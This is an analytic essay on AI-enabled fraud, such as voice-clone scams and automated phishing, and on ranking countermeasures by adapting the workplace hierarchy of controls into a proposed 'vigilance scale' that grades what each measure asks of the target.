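# Ranking measures against AI-enabled fraud and manipulation by how little they depend on the target's vigilance

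## AI-enabled scams and manipulation, and how workplaces rank safety measures

In AI-enabled fraud, criminals use artificial intelligence for part of the work, such as finding victims, writing messages, imitating a voice or keeping a conversation going. Most of the tricks predate the technology, including the relative in trouble, the false invoice, the invented investment and the sweetheart who needs money for a visa. AI has made them cheaper to run and harder to recognise. Measures against them range from safeguards inside AI models, through blocks on phone calls and bank transfers, to advice on how to spot a fake voice. These measures differ widely in how much they require of the target, the person the fraudster tries to deceive. Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures in a similar way, using what they call the hierarchy of controls.

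### Fraud and manipulation

Fraud is deception that ends in the theft of money, passwords or personal data. British banks divide it by who sends the payment. In unauthorised fraud, a third party makes the transaction without the account holder's permission, typically with stolen card details, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. In authorised fraud, usually called an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. Such a payment passes many security checks because the real customer logs in and confirms it.

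Manipulation works on beliefs or choices. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of research on AI risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it as influencing someone in pursuit of a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse, though they note that researchers disagree about how to separate the two. Most frauds involve manipulation, but it is also common without fraud. For example, a developer may tune a companion chatbot to keep people talking until some of them depend on it, or a political group may spread extremist views with AI-written text. Neither case need involve a financial loss, and often nobody breaks a law. Fraud also produces a payment or login that some firm could stop, which manipulation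 often does not.

### An AI-assisted scam, stage by stage

In the summer of 2025 Sharon Brightwell, a retiree in Dover, Florida, answered a call and heard what sounded like her daughter April crying. *The Three-Second Theft* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post about the case, which local news had covered, says that April was at work that morning and that the crying came from voice-cloning software, which imitates a particular speaker from a short recording. By its account, the voice said that April had been texting while driving and had hit a pregnant woman, and that the police had taken her phone. A man then came on the line, claimed to be April's attorney and asked for $15,000 in cash for bail. He told Brightwell not to tell her bank what the money was for, since that might damage April's credit. Within the hour she had withdrawn the money and handed it to a courier.

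Before such a call, somebody has to learn that the target has a daughter, what her name is and what she sounds like. AI makes this research faster. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an AI tool gathered public information about its targets, and its findings were comprehensive and accurate in 88% of cases. AI agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, can now do both this research and the rest of the job. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security research, describes agents that collect personal details, build a profile, write and send the email, and then improve on the results. Platforms could make personal information harder to harvest in bulk, employers could publish less about their staff, and AI developers could have their models refuse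 the profiling. The target has less influence than one might expect. In the Florida case, the recording was of April, so it would not have helped Brightwell to protect her own voice.

For written messages, AI helps scammers more by saving labor than by making the messages more persuasive. In the same 2024 experiment, 54% of recipients clicked the link in emails written by human experts and 54% clicked in fully automated ones, which took much less time to produce. The rate for a control group of emails was 12%. Voice cloning, by contrast, lets criminals imitate a stranger's daughter, which few could have done unaided. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook AI clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. The model's developer has its best opportunity to intervene here, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and watch for abuse. It loses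 that power over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run elsewhere.

The message then has to reach the target. A phone network carried the call to Brightwell, so a telecoms firm could in principle have stopped it. APP scams in Britain more often reach victims through online platforms. UK Finance traces 66% of cases to online sources and 17% to telecoms, but telecoms cases are larger on average and make up 28% of the money lost, against 32% for online cases. These shares rest on what victims remember about how the fraud began. AI helps scammers vary their messages and keep conversations going. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates make trafficked workers court strangers online and steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments.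 Some syndicates had begun to generate a unique version of each "wrong number" greeting, which presumably makes the greetings harder to catch with filters that look for repeated text. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) describes automated pipelines that keep up one conversation across several channels, so each platform may have only part of it.

The scammers won Brightwell's trust in minutes, mostly through the voice. A marketing professor consulted about a similar case in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) says that a familiar voice lowers our defences. The compounds need weeks to win trust, and most of their labour goes into this stage and the first contact. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people worked only on these two stages. All 34 insiders they asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly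 to polish and translate messages and draft replies.

The same researchers tested whether AI could do all of the trust-building. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of them and the human partner 18%, or roughly ten people against four. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and installing an app is a much smaller request than handing over savings, so the gap is little guide to how many people would do the latter. It does suggest that AI can do the trust-building. The chat platform and the AI model's developer could both intervene, as could a relative if the target mentions the new friend.

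At the payment stage, a bank can question, delay or refuse a withdrawal, and an employer can require a second person to approve a large transfer. The caller in Florida had prepared for questions from the bank by giving Brightwell a reason to mislead the cashier. UK Finance reports that criminals who want access to an account instead of a transfer persuade customers to share one-time passcodes, then use them to register a digital wallet. In the compounds, AI had taken over the least work at this stage. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior human staff took over for the final extraction, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

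A courier took Brightwell's money. In other scams, the money goes into cryptocurrency or through mule accounts, whose holders let criminals use them to move money. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection to banks, write in a foreword to the UK Finance report that criminals use deepfakes and synthetic identities to get past identity checks when they open accounts. The receiving bank can check new accounts more closely and freeze suspicious ones. By this stage, the target can do little except report the loss quickly.

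### The scale, and how much of it is AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts public complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts reported losses for 2025 at $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud committed through the internet or other technology accounts for $17.7 billion of that. The 22,364 complaints that mention AI account for $893 million, or about 4% of total losses, though the share varies by type of crime.

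| Type of complaint, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |
| Investment scams | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fraudulent payment requests to firms) | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support scams | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |

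These shares depend on what victims noticed. The FBI takes the low figure for investment scams as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved, and the interviews from the compounds support that reading. The bureau blames cryptocurrency investment fraud, which makes up $7.2 billion of the losses, largely on organised groups in Southeast Asia, and all 34 insiders from that industry reported using ChatGPT every day. However, the use of AI in a fraud does not always affect the loss, since a scammer who corrects his grammar with a chatbot might well have taken the money without it.

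Victims can also make the opposite mistake and hear AI where there is none. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 listeners 16 short scam-style recordings, eight synthetic and eight read by people. Listeners classified 37.5% correctly. Most of them took six of the synthetic clips for human and five of the human ones for AI, often with some confidence. The study was small and used generic synthetic voices rather than clones of people the listeners knew. Still, if people do this badly when asked to listen for AI, a victim's memory of a frightening call is poor evidence of whether the voice was AI.

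In Britain, UK Finance reports that criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, up 4%. Unauthorised losses fell by 5% to £703.4 million, while losses to authorised push payment (APP) scams rose by 19% to £576.4 million. The APP tables sort cases by scam type, payment type and payment channel, but don't record whether the criminal used AI. Voice cloning lends itself most obviously to impersonation, yet losses to impersonation scams fell to their lowest level since 2020. The growth in APP losses came from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams, in which victims pay the person they intend to pay. Losses to these four rose by 35% to £437 million.

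So the total is large, but AI's share of it is unknown. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI-enabled crime in general. They say individual cases are well documented, but there is little systematic data, and embarrassment keeps some victims from reporting.

### The hierarchy of controls

Factories and laboratories have long faced a similar choice between removing a hazard and telling people to be careful around it. The standard answer is the *Hierarchy of Controls*, in which the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) lists five levels of action in order of preference. For example, a print shop might use solvent-based inks that give off harmful vapour.

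1. **Elimination** removes the hazard at its source. The shop changes its process so that it no longer uses ink at all.
2. **Substitution** replaces the source with something safer, such as plant-based inks. The shop has to check that the new inks do not bring risks of their own.
3. **Engineering controls** keep the hazard from reaching the worker. The shop installs ventilation that draws the vapour away.
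4. **Administrative controls** change how people work. The shop trains its staff and rotates them, so that nobody spends a whole day at the press.
5. **Personal protective equipment** (PPE) is what the worker wears, in this case a respirator.

NIOSH uses this order because the upper three levels control exposure "without significant human interaction". Ventilation, for example, protects workers even when they are new or tired. The lower two levels require continuing effort from workers and their supervisors, and PPE protects only those who use it correctly and consistently.

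The line between a barrier and a rule is not always sharp, and some barriers are much better than others. NIOSH gives five marks of the most effective engineering controls:

- they are part of the equipment's original design;
- they stop the hazard where it arises, so that it never reaches the worker;
- they prevent users from modifying or interfering with them;
- they need minimal action from the user;
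- they operate correctly without disrupting the work or making it harder.

The requirement that users cannot interfere with the control, which stops an impatient operator from defeating a machine guard, also matters a good deal for fraud. A bank's safeguard has to withstand interference from a customer whom a criminal is coaching over the phone, as happened to Brightwell.

Cost complicates the choice of measures. Elimination and substitution can be the hardest to fit into an existing process, though they may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. Engineering controls often cost more at the outset and less over time. PPE seems cheap at first but becomes expensive when an employer has to supply it to many people every day. A high-ranking measure does not always make the lower ones unnecessary. NIOSH's training page gives the example of staff who prepare chemotherapy drugs under a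 ventilated hood and also wear protective equipment. NIOSH describes the order as one of "general effectiveness", which allows for exceptions and leaves open how well the order has been tested. It is firmer about PPE, the lowest level, advising employers not to rely on it alone when other effective controls are available.

Much public advice about AI scams belongs at that bottom level. UK Finance says individuals need to be "continually vigilant", and the professor in Arshad's article recommends that every family agree on a safe word. Vigilance here means noticing a threat, judging it correctly and acting on that judgement in time. Brightwell had less than an hour to do all of this, while she believed her daughter was under arrest. The developer, the phone company and the bank were under no such strain. Which measures still protect a person who is tired, hurried or trusting, and who should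 have to provide them?

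## How good the evidence for the ranking is, and whether it carries over to fraud

The hierarchy of controls began as professional advice, and most of the testing came later. *What is a safety 'control'?* (Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, 2026) traces it to industrial hygiene. In 1955 the US National Safety Council printed a three-step order in its accident prevention manual: eliminate the hazard, or else guard it at its source, or else give the operator protective equipment. Later versions differ. One American standard, for example, puts warnings on a separate level above administrative controls. R. L. Barnett, whom Raheemy and colleagues cite, reviewed 66 publications on such rankings, counted 21 versions of the hierarchy and concluded that they came from consensus or speculation, with little research behind the order. The ranking could still be right despite how it arose, and a large review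 of workplace studies gives some idea of whether it is.

### What 120 workplace interventions achieved

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) compares the main ways of preventing workplace accidents. It was published with the Campbell Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews for policymakers. The review selected 100 studies, covering 120 interventions, from more than 60,000 records. Sixteen were randomised trials. Another 30 compared workplaces with and without a measure, before and after it was introduced, but did not assign the workplaces at random. The other 54 tracked injuries through repeated measurements over time, which is often the only way to study the effect of a law.

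The reviewers rated the evidence as high quality for 38 of the 120 interventions (32%), moderate for 32 and low for 50. Thirty-five interventions came from health and social care, more than from any other sector, and 20 concerned needlestick injuries. Only four studies looked at deaths.

The review reports most results as odds ratios. The odds of an injury are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio is the odds with the measure divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 0.5 means the measure halved the odds, and 1 means no difference. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval. If it includes 1, chance alone could explain the result.

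| Type of intervention | Follow-up | Odds ratio | Reviewers' rating of the evidence, then of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Immediate | 0.33 (0.21–0.51), one trial | Limited; strong to very strong |
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) in non-randomised studies; 0.72 (0.29–1.83) in one trial | Strong; moderate |
| Engineering controls | 1–3 years | 0.44 (0.26–0.74), one study | Insufficient; strong |
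| Engineering controls | Over 3 years | 0.27 (0.14–0.52), one study | Insufficient; very strong |
| Enforcement of safety law | Over 3 years | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) | Strong; little |
| Measures combined across individual and organisation | Up to 1 year | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) in non-randomised studies; 0.88 (0.67–1.17) in one trial | Moderate; none to moderate |
| Counselling and group discussion | Up to 1 year | 0.67 (0.38–1.21) | Limited; none |
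| Counselling and group discussion | 1–3 years | 0.52 (0.29–0.93) in one trial; 0.53 (0.36–0.77) in one non-randomised study | Limited; strong |
| Teaching and education | Up to 1 year | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | Limited; none |
| Physical training | Up to 1 year | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) | Limited; none |

Dyreborg and colleagues could not pool the results for other types of measure and judged them case by case. They found limited evidence that new laws, economic incentives and better safety leadership have small to moderate effects. Individual coaching had little or no effect. They had too little evidence to reach a conclusion about safety campaigns and administrative controls.

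Engineering controls rank highest, but the evidence for them is weaker than the table may suggest. The pooled 0.28 comes from one study of safer box cutters and one of better-designed bins for used needles and blades. The bins cut the odds of injuries from the bins themselves to 0.18, but the odds of all sharps injuries only to 0.85. The 0.44 comes from a redesigned production line in a paper mill. Before the redesign, the line had about six times as many accidents as the department it was compared with, so some of the improvement may have been a return to normal. Where a randomised trial and weaker designs tested the same type of measure over the first year, the trial found the smaller effect.

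The review also cannot test all five levels of the hierarchy, because it groups elimination and substitution with engineering controls, which it recommends future studies separate, and has almost no evidence on administrative controls. It can only broadly compare changing the workplace with changing the worker, but the evidence for that comparison is fairly good. West Virginia logging companies that replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines cut their odds of injury (odds ratio 0.27). A programme for the state's logging industry that offered eight hours of training, site visits and incentives left the odds unchanged (odds ratio 1.00, 0.44–2.27).

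### The decision to use a protection

Dyreborg and colleagues' central finding is that engineering controls worked best when they required no "decision-to-use", meaning that nobody at the workplace had to choose to apply the protection. In their clearest example, two health-care employers trained staff on safer needles and then removed the old ones, and needlestick injuries fell by 51% and 80%. A Texas hospital introduced safer devices but left the old ones within reach, and its injuries fell by 22%. Equipment for lifting patients had uneven results for a similar reason. At one medical centre, few staff adopted it, and it made no difference to injuries.

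The idea is older than the review. William Haddon, a physician who led the first US federal road-safety agency, argued in the 1960s that injuries happen when hazardous energy reaches a person. As Raheemy and colleagues recount, in 1973 he listed ten ways to prevent the damage, from never building up the energy, through separating it from people by distance, time or a barrier, to treating the injured. Most of them act on the energy or on what lies between it and the person. Injury-prevention specialists came to call a protection passive if it works without any action by the person protected, and active if it doesn't. An airbag is passive, while an ordinary seat belt is active because it protects only those who fasten it. Some engineers use the words differently and call an automatic shutdown active because something has to trigger it. For fraud, it matters more whether the target has to trigger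 the protection.

The review by Dyreborg and colleagues gives only limited support to the claim that passive engineering controls work better than active ones. Pooling the controlled studies of passive controls gave an odds ratio of 0.31 (0.24–0.42), but the review gives no matching figure for active ones. In the studies that followed injuries over time, where the two could be compared, the results were almost the same, at 0.58 (0.46–0.71) for passive controls and 0.55 (0.30–1.01) for active ones. The reviewers still take this as a sign that passive controls do better, apparently because the result for active controls is less certain, which is a generous reading. They are also inconsistent about what counts as passive, listing ceiling lifts for patients among the controls that work independently of behaviour and later among those that staff must decide to use.

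The finding rests mostly on comparisons between individual workplaces, such as the hospitals with and without old needles. They are persuasive because the mechanism is visible, but there are only a few of them.

Some of the review's other results suggest that a measure's level in the hierarchy matters less than whether people have to decide to use it. Even a bottom-level measure can evidently work well if someone has the power to enforce it. The review's engineering controls include double gloves for surgeons, which produced the 0.33 in the table, and a new protective uniform for New York firefighters, which was associated with an odds ratio of 0.36 for leg burns. NIOSH would class both as personal protective equipment, the bottom level. But the fire department required the uniform throughout, so no firefighter had to decide at the scene whether to wear it. At a Norwegian metalworking site,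 the employer made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers after two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed down for ten years. The study had no comparison group, but a fall of 93% is hard to attribute to chance.

The review's searches ended in July 2015, so it misses more than a decade of research. It also could not assess publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published more often than failures, which would make every type of measure look better than it is. The review warns against reading its results as a case for abolishing training, which it describes as ineffective "in the absence of other efforts".

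### Safety training on its own

An earlier review, published by NIOSH and Canada's Institute for Work & Health as *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Training and Education* (2010), looked at training alone. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues published the journal version, *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, in 2012. In 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007, they found strong evidence that training changes how people behave at work, but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries, illnesses or symptoms.

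Stephenson (2010) notes in *The Effectiveness of Workplace Training* that the research team could not link training to health because it relied only on randomised trials, which are often expensive and sometimes impractical in workplaces. This lack of evidence does not show that training fails, but she takes it partly as a sign that training alone is not enough. She says it also needs management commitment and a wider programme to find and control hazards. The difference between changing behaviour and reducing injuries matters for fraud too, because staff may click on fewer test emails after a course without the firm losing any less.

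Training programmes also differ widely. Among the studies in the Dyreborg review, a single session built around a 14-minute video had no measurable effect on American loggers. A Swedish telephone company gave its drivers nearly eight hours of instruction, most of it in real traffic, and the odds ratio for an accident was 0.60 (0.43–0.83). Group discussions at the same company did slightly better, at 0.53, while a safety campaign may have done harm, at 1.39 (0.96–2.01). The drivers practised a skill they used every day, whereas a person may hear a convincing voice clone only once in their life, and training can't be timed to come just before it.

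### The case against the hierarchy in hospitals

The most direct criticism of the ranking comes from health care. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2018) studied clinical teams at four British hospitals that had learned to look for hazards before anyone was harmed. The teams planned 42 measures against sepsis, blood clots and medication errors. Using NIOSH's levels, the researchers classed 35 as administrative, six as engineering controls and one as substitution. The substitution replaced various devices for preventing blood clots with one standard pump. One engineering control was prescribing software that held a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it.

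Liberati and colleagues suspect that the fault lies with the hierarchy rather than with how hospitals choose safety measures, and they raise three objections to the hierarchy.

They argue first that the hierarchy's categories hide differences in quality. Training can mean a lecture or a realistic group simulation, and the hierarchy rates both the same. In their own data, the administrative measures included a trolley that kept sepsis treatment equipment in one place and a noticeboard naming the month's best performer, and these probably didn't work equally well.

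NIOSH presents the order as one of general effectiveness, so a good measure from a low level may well beat a poor one from a higher level. But if measures within a level vary widely in effectiveness, a hospital or a bank can learn rather little about a particular measure from its level. The results for the Swedish drivers and the American loggers suggest that training does vary this widely.

Liberati and colleagues also object that the hierarchy ignores how well a measure fits the hazard. If staff make mistakes because they do not know a procedure, teaching them may help more than new equipment. This objection is easier to answer. No measure at any level works against the wrong hazard, and Dyreborg and colleagues found that interventions did better when they rested on firm evidence about the cause of the injuries. Defenders of the hierarchy can accept that fit comes first and still use the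 ranking to choose among measures that fit, as the logging companies could have done.

Their remaining objection, to which I find no good reply, is that the hierarchy describes only the measure itself and leaves out the organisation around it. Senior managers have to back a measure, influential clinicians have to support it, and somebody has to keep it going after the first few months. A defender of the hierarchy can say that a built-in barrier needs less of this support from day to day, which is much of its appeal, but somebody still has to install it. The best needle results came from employers that also withdrew the old stock. The Texas hospital had the engineering control but didn't withdraw the old stock, and it did much worse.

 

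One weakness of the study is that it did not measure outcomes. The finding that 35 of 42 measures were administrative shows what the teams planned, not what worked, and the teams may have proposed only what they had the authority to do. Liberati and colleagues also say that applying the hierarchy directly to clinical settings lacks validity. That is hard to reconcile with the needle studies, since much of the best evidence for engineering controls comes from health care, unless the kind of hazard matters. An employer can replace a needle, whereas recognising sepsis takes judgement. Recognising a scam also takes judgement, but most scams need a call, a login or a payment that some firm could stop.

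### From workplace hazards to fraudsters

None of the odds ratios above can be used to forecast results for fraud. They do support a more general idea that might carry over, that a protection works more reliably when it does not depend on a frightened or distracted person to apply it. Fraud differs from a workplace hazard in at least four ways that make this idea less certain to hold.

**Criminals adapt to controls, unlike a hazard such as solvent vapour.** When one route closes, fraud can move to another channel, victim or payment type, which is called displacement. Suppose a bank's new check stops 80% of the losses on one type of payment, but criminals recover half of the blocked amount by other routes. The true reduction is then 40%, although the bank's figures for that payment type show 80%. A later section gives British figures on how much displacement occurs in practice.

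The workplace literature is little help here. Only four of the 120 interventions in the Dyreborg review dealt with assault or violence. In one study, small liquor stores that changed how they handled cash and improved their lighting and signs had fewer robberies than stores that did not take part. But if some robbers moved to those other stores, the comparison overstates the benefit. A randomised trial of a similar programme, which let businesses choose which recommendations to follow, found no clear effect (0.88, with a range of 0.67–1.17).

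Criminals also adapt to vigilance, often more easily than to barriers. A gang that meets a blocked payment type needs new accounts or a new channel, but one that meets a target who has learned the warning signs may need only a new script. Sharon Brightwell's caller had already prepared her for the bank's questions. However, criminals can probe a fixed rule until they learn its limits, while an alert person may notice something that no rule anticipated. On balance, barriers are probably still preferable, but a barrier against fraud needs regular revision, unlike a guard on a machine.

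**The tools used for fraud also have honest uses.** Nobody at the print shop wants the vapour, but many people want voice synthesis, cheap calls and instant payments, so removing these altogether would often do more harm than good. Hospitals faced a similar problem with needles, and solved it by changing the needle while continuing to give injections. That kind of substitution carries over well to fraud. Blocking is harder, because someone has to tell fraudulent uses from honest ones. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a check that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly stops 1% of honest payments would stop about 111 honest payments for each fraud it caught. The workplace studies mostly counted injuries, so they provide little evidence about side effects like this one.

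**No single employer is in charge.** This may be the most serious difference, because the best workplace results depended on an employer that could remove the alternative. The Texas hospital, where the old devices were still within reach, got a weaker result even though its staff had nothing to gain from an injury. An AI developer can put safeguards on its own model, but it cannot withdraw the open-weight models already on other people's computers. Criminals will choose an unprotected model whenever one is good enough.

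Law can supply some of the missing authority, and the workplace evidence on this is more directly useful. Dyreborg and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.68 (0.66–0.70) for needlestick injuries after a US law required safer needles. They found no convincing effect from laws that required training for surface miners or for teenagers who drive tractors. A rule requiring manufacturers to isolate machinery from its power supply did not measurably reduce machinery deaths in manufacturing either, and the researchers who studied it thought poor compliance might be the reason. With so few laws to compare, this evidence is suggestive at most, but it favours rules that require a specific protection, with some check that firms have installed it.

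**The target may insist on going ahead.** Workers sometimes bypass a safety guard to save time, but seldom because someone they trust is telling them to. Raheemy and colleagues describe a strict standard that requires controls against fatal accidents to work even when someone makes an unintentional error. But a deceived customer sends the money on purpose. She may lie to the cashier to do it, and will look for another way if the bank refuses. An employer can dismiss a worker who will not wear goggles, but a bank's customer is an adult with a claim to spend her own money as she likes.

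For fraud, unlike in a factory, protection without a decision-to-use therefore has to mean that the safeguard switches on automatically and that the target cannot switch it off. A warning that appears automatically on a payment screen still leaves the customer to decide whether to heed it, perhaps with the criminal on the phone explaining why she should not. A delay that she cannot waive removes that decision, though it also holds up legitimate payments.

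## How to rank a measure by what it asks of the target

A bank can check whether a safeguard switches on automatically and whether a customer can switch it off. To compare that safeguard with a training course, a call-blocking system or a label on a video, the bank also needs a common scale for how much the target still has to do and an estimate of how much loss each measure prevents.

### Earlier rankings

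*Phishing* (2024), Janis König's comment piece for the German technology site heise, applies the workplace hierarchy to phishing emails, which trick staff into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. A company would eliminate the hazard by doing without email that outsiders can reach, at least for employees who don't need a public address. A contact form reduces the hazard, because it limits what a stranger can send and lets the whole support team see it. Technical measures such as mail scanners and attachment blocks rank next, followed by fixed procedures for certain tasks. König counts flags on suspicious messages as protective equipment, since a flag helps only staff who have learned how to respond to it. These examples make the upper levels look more practical than they first sound. However, König offers no data and assumes that measures get weaker further down the hierarchy.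 The workplace evidence for that assumption is mixed.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety in technical standards, gives a shorter ranking. Designers should first make a product safe in itself, then add guards and protective devices, and give users information last. As Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the assumption is that safety built into a product tends to last, whereas guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may ignore instructions. They try to arrange safeguards for advanced AI in the same order, from the training data through the model to the system around it and the wider ecosystem. Their first step, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, resembles inherently safe design, but the evidence they cite suggests that it can keep a model ignorant of complex science and does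 less about simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Writing a plausible fake message from a bank takes only ordinary fluency, so filtering would presumably do little to prevent it.

Both rankings sort measures mainly by where they act, and neither grades them by what the person at risk has to do. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a much larger catalogue, has the same gap. It sorts 831 measures from 13 frameworks into governance, technical, operational and transparency measures. One of its subcategories covers both filtering AI-generated content, which requires nothing of the audience, and labelling it, which helps only people who read the label and draw the right conclusion.

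Public-health researchers have come closer to ranking measures this way. In *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* (2016), Adams, Mytton and colleagues compare two ways of getting folic acid to women who are trying to conceive. A leaflet works only if a woman sees it, reads it, understands it, buys the supplements and takes them, and some women drop out at each step. If millers add folic acid to flour, a woman only has to keep eating bread to get it.

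*Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework* (Garrott, Ogilvie and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a classification. It records whether people have to change their routine to encounter a measure, how the measure works, and whether they have to engage with it knowingly. In a first test, 22 experts coded 53 diet and exercise programmes, with two coding each, and their agreement ranged from none to moderate. Members of the research team later coded 31 programmes under more detailed rules and reached moderate to substantial agreement. The researchers advise deciding in advance which component of a programme and which group of people each grade refers to.

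In those 31 programmes, the demands on people seemed to be related to whether better-off groups benefited more, but not to whether the programme worked overall. Few of them could work without people's engagement, so this is weak evidence. A broader review, *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* (Hayre, Canning and colleagues, 2026), supports the link with inequality. It drew on 35 systematic reviews and found that measures requiring little of individuals, such as welfare payments and smoke-free laws, narrowed health gaps most consistently, while demanding programmes could widen them. If fraud is similar, advice to stay alert will mainly protect people who have time, confidence and somebody to ask.

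### The vigilance scale

The vigilance scale grades a measure by the most demanding thing the target has to do for it to work.

| Grade | What the target has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A phone network blocks the call before it rings |
| 1 | Set up the protection once, in advance | She registers a security key for her email account |
| 2 | Accept a stop that applies by default | She waits while the bank holds a payment |
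| 3 | Answer a prompt correctly each time | She reads a warning and cancels the payment |
| 4 | Notice the threat unprompted | She realises that the voice on the phone is a clone |

A family safe word gets a 4. Agreeing on it takes one conversation in advance, which would be grade 1, but someone must also think to ask for it while a familiar voice is crying. A stop gets a 2 only if the target cannot waive it. If she can, it gets a 3, because she then has to respond to it correctly. Routine acts that need no judgement do not raise the grade. The owner of a security key, a small device that proves her identity to a website, may have to use it at every login, but she has nothing to assess and cannot forget to use it, because the site will not let her in without it.

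The order of grades 1 and 2 is the most open to argument. The scale ranks setting up a protection ahead of waiting out a hold because setup requires nothing of the target during the scam. She can do it beforehand, when she is calm. A hold comes in the middle of the scam, perhaps while a criminal is urging her to find a way round it. However, setting up a protection takes some effort while waiting takes none, and fewer people may end up with the protection because many never set it up.

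Grades 3 and 4 both rely on the target's judgement during the scam, but a grade 3 prompt tells her when to use it. *APOLLO* (2024), a paper on phishing warnings, describes how people pay less attention to a warning they keep seeing. The preparation at grade 4 also has limits. In *Phishing attacks*, its guide for organisations, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends relevant training but warns that no amount of it will help people spot every phishing email.

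Designers can sometimes lower a measure's grade without new technology. Early antivirus programs prompted users to choose what to do about every virus found. Cranor notes in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) that many later programs repaired or isolated infected files by default. That change moved much the same detection software from grade 3 to grade 0.

The scale is new, and nobody has tested whether two raters would give the same measure the same grade. Garrott and colleagues' experience suggests that raters would often disagree at first.

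### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a bank is considering a 24-hour hold on any first payment over £1,000 to a new payee, during which its staff would check the receiving account.

1. Name the target and the harm. Here the target is a customer whom a criminal has persuaded to pay, and the harm is the money she loses. In a company, the target might be an accounts clerk and the employer would bear the loss. A measure can have different grades for different people, so each group needs its own entry.

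2. Place the measure at a stage of the scam: research on the target, creation of the message or voice, delivery, trust-building, payment or login, or moving the money on. The hold acts at payment. The stage determines how much time is left. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, define a "decision margin", the time between an intervention and the moment when the target can complete what the criminal wants. An alert that arrives after that moment has prevented nothing, even if it is correct.

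3. List every act the measure needs from the target, including those that seem too obvious to mention. Cranor's checklist helps here. People have to notice a warning, understand it, know what to do about it, remember that at the right time, want to comply and be able to. Adams and colleagues illustrate the cost of each extra act by assuming that 20% of people drop out at every step. On that assumption, only 33% would complete five steps. A safe word has about five: agree on it, remember it, think of asking for it, reject the caller's excuse for not knowing it, and hang up. For the hold, the list contains only waiting.

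4. Grade the measure on the vigilance scale by the hardest act on the list. The hold gets a 2.

5. Assign a level in the hierarchy of controls, going by what the measure does and not by the technology in it. The hold is an engineering control because it puts a barrier between the criminal and the money. Alerts and labels are harder to place. WorkSafe Saskatchewan (2026), a Canadian workplace-safety body, has a separate level for "systems that increase awareness", between engineering and administrative controls, and this suits them better than any of the usual five.

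6. Record the measure's coverage, its false alarms and the ways round it. The hold misses payments below £1,000, payments to existing payees and cash. A criminal can split a large payment into small ones or send the customer to a branch. As with the payment check described earlier, false alarms depend on how rare fraud is. With the same accuracy, a defence in an example from Ho and colleagues interrupts about 11 honest people for each attack it stops if one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, and about one if one in 100 is. A bank can therefore cut false alarms by checking only the kinds of payment in which fraud is common, though it then covers less.

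7. Note whose vigilance replaces the target's. The hold relies on bank staff to recognise a suspicious account. They have training, colleagues to consult and no frightened relative on the line, so they are usually better placed than the customer. They can still be tired or have too many cases. An auditor should ask how many alerts each of them handles in a day and how many frauds they miss.

### Where the grade and the level differ

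In general, higher levels of the hierarchy require less of the target, but there are exceptions in both directions. A security key is a good engineering control because a well-designed key checks the website's address and will not work on an imitation. But it protects only people who have registered it, so it gets a 1.

Two-person approval is an administrative control, a level below. If the payment software holds a payment until a colleague confirms it, a clerk who gets a call from a fake finance director only has to accept the stop, which is grade 2, and does not have to recognise the fake. The colleague can check the request against an invoice or ring the director on a known number instead of judging the voice. If the rule exists only in a staff handbook, the clerk has to remember it and follow it under pressure, which raises the grade to 3. The compulsory goggles at the Norwegian metalworking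 site, a bottom-level measure that worked well, are a similar case.

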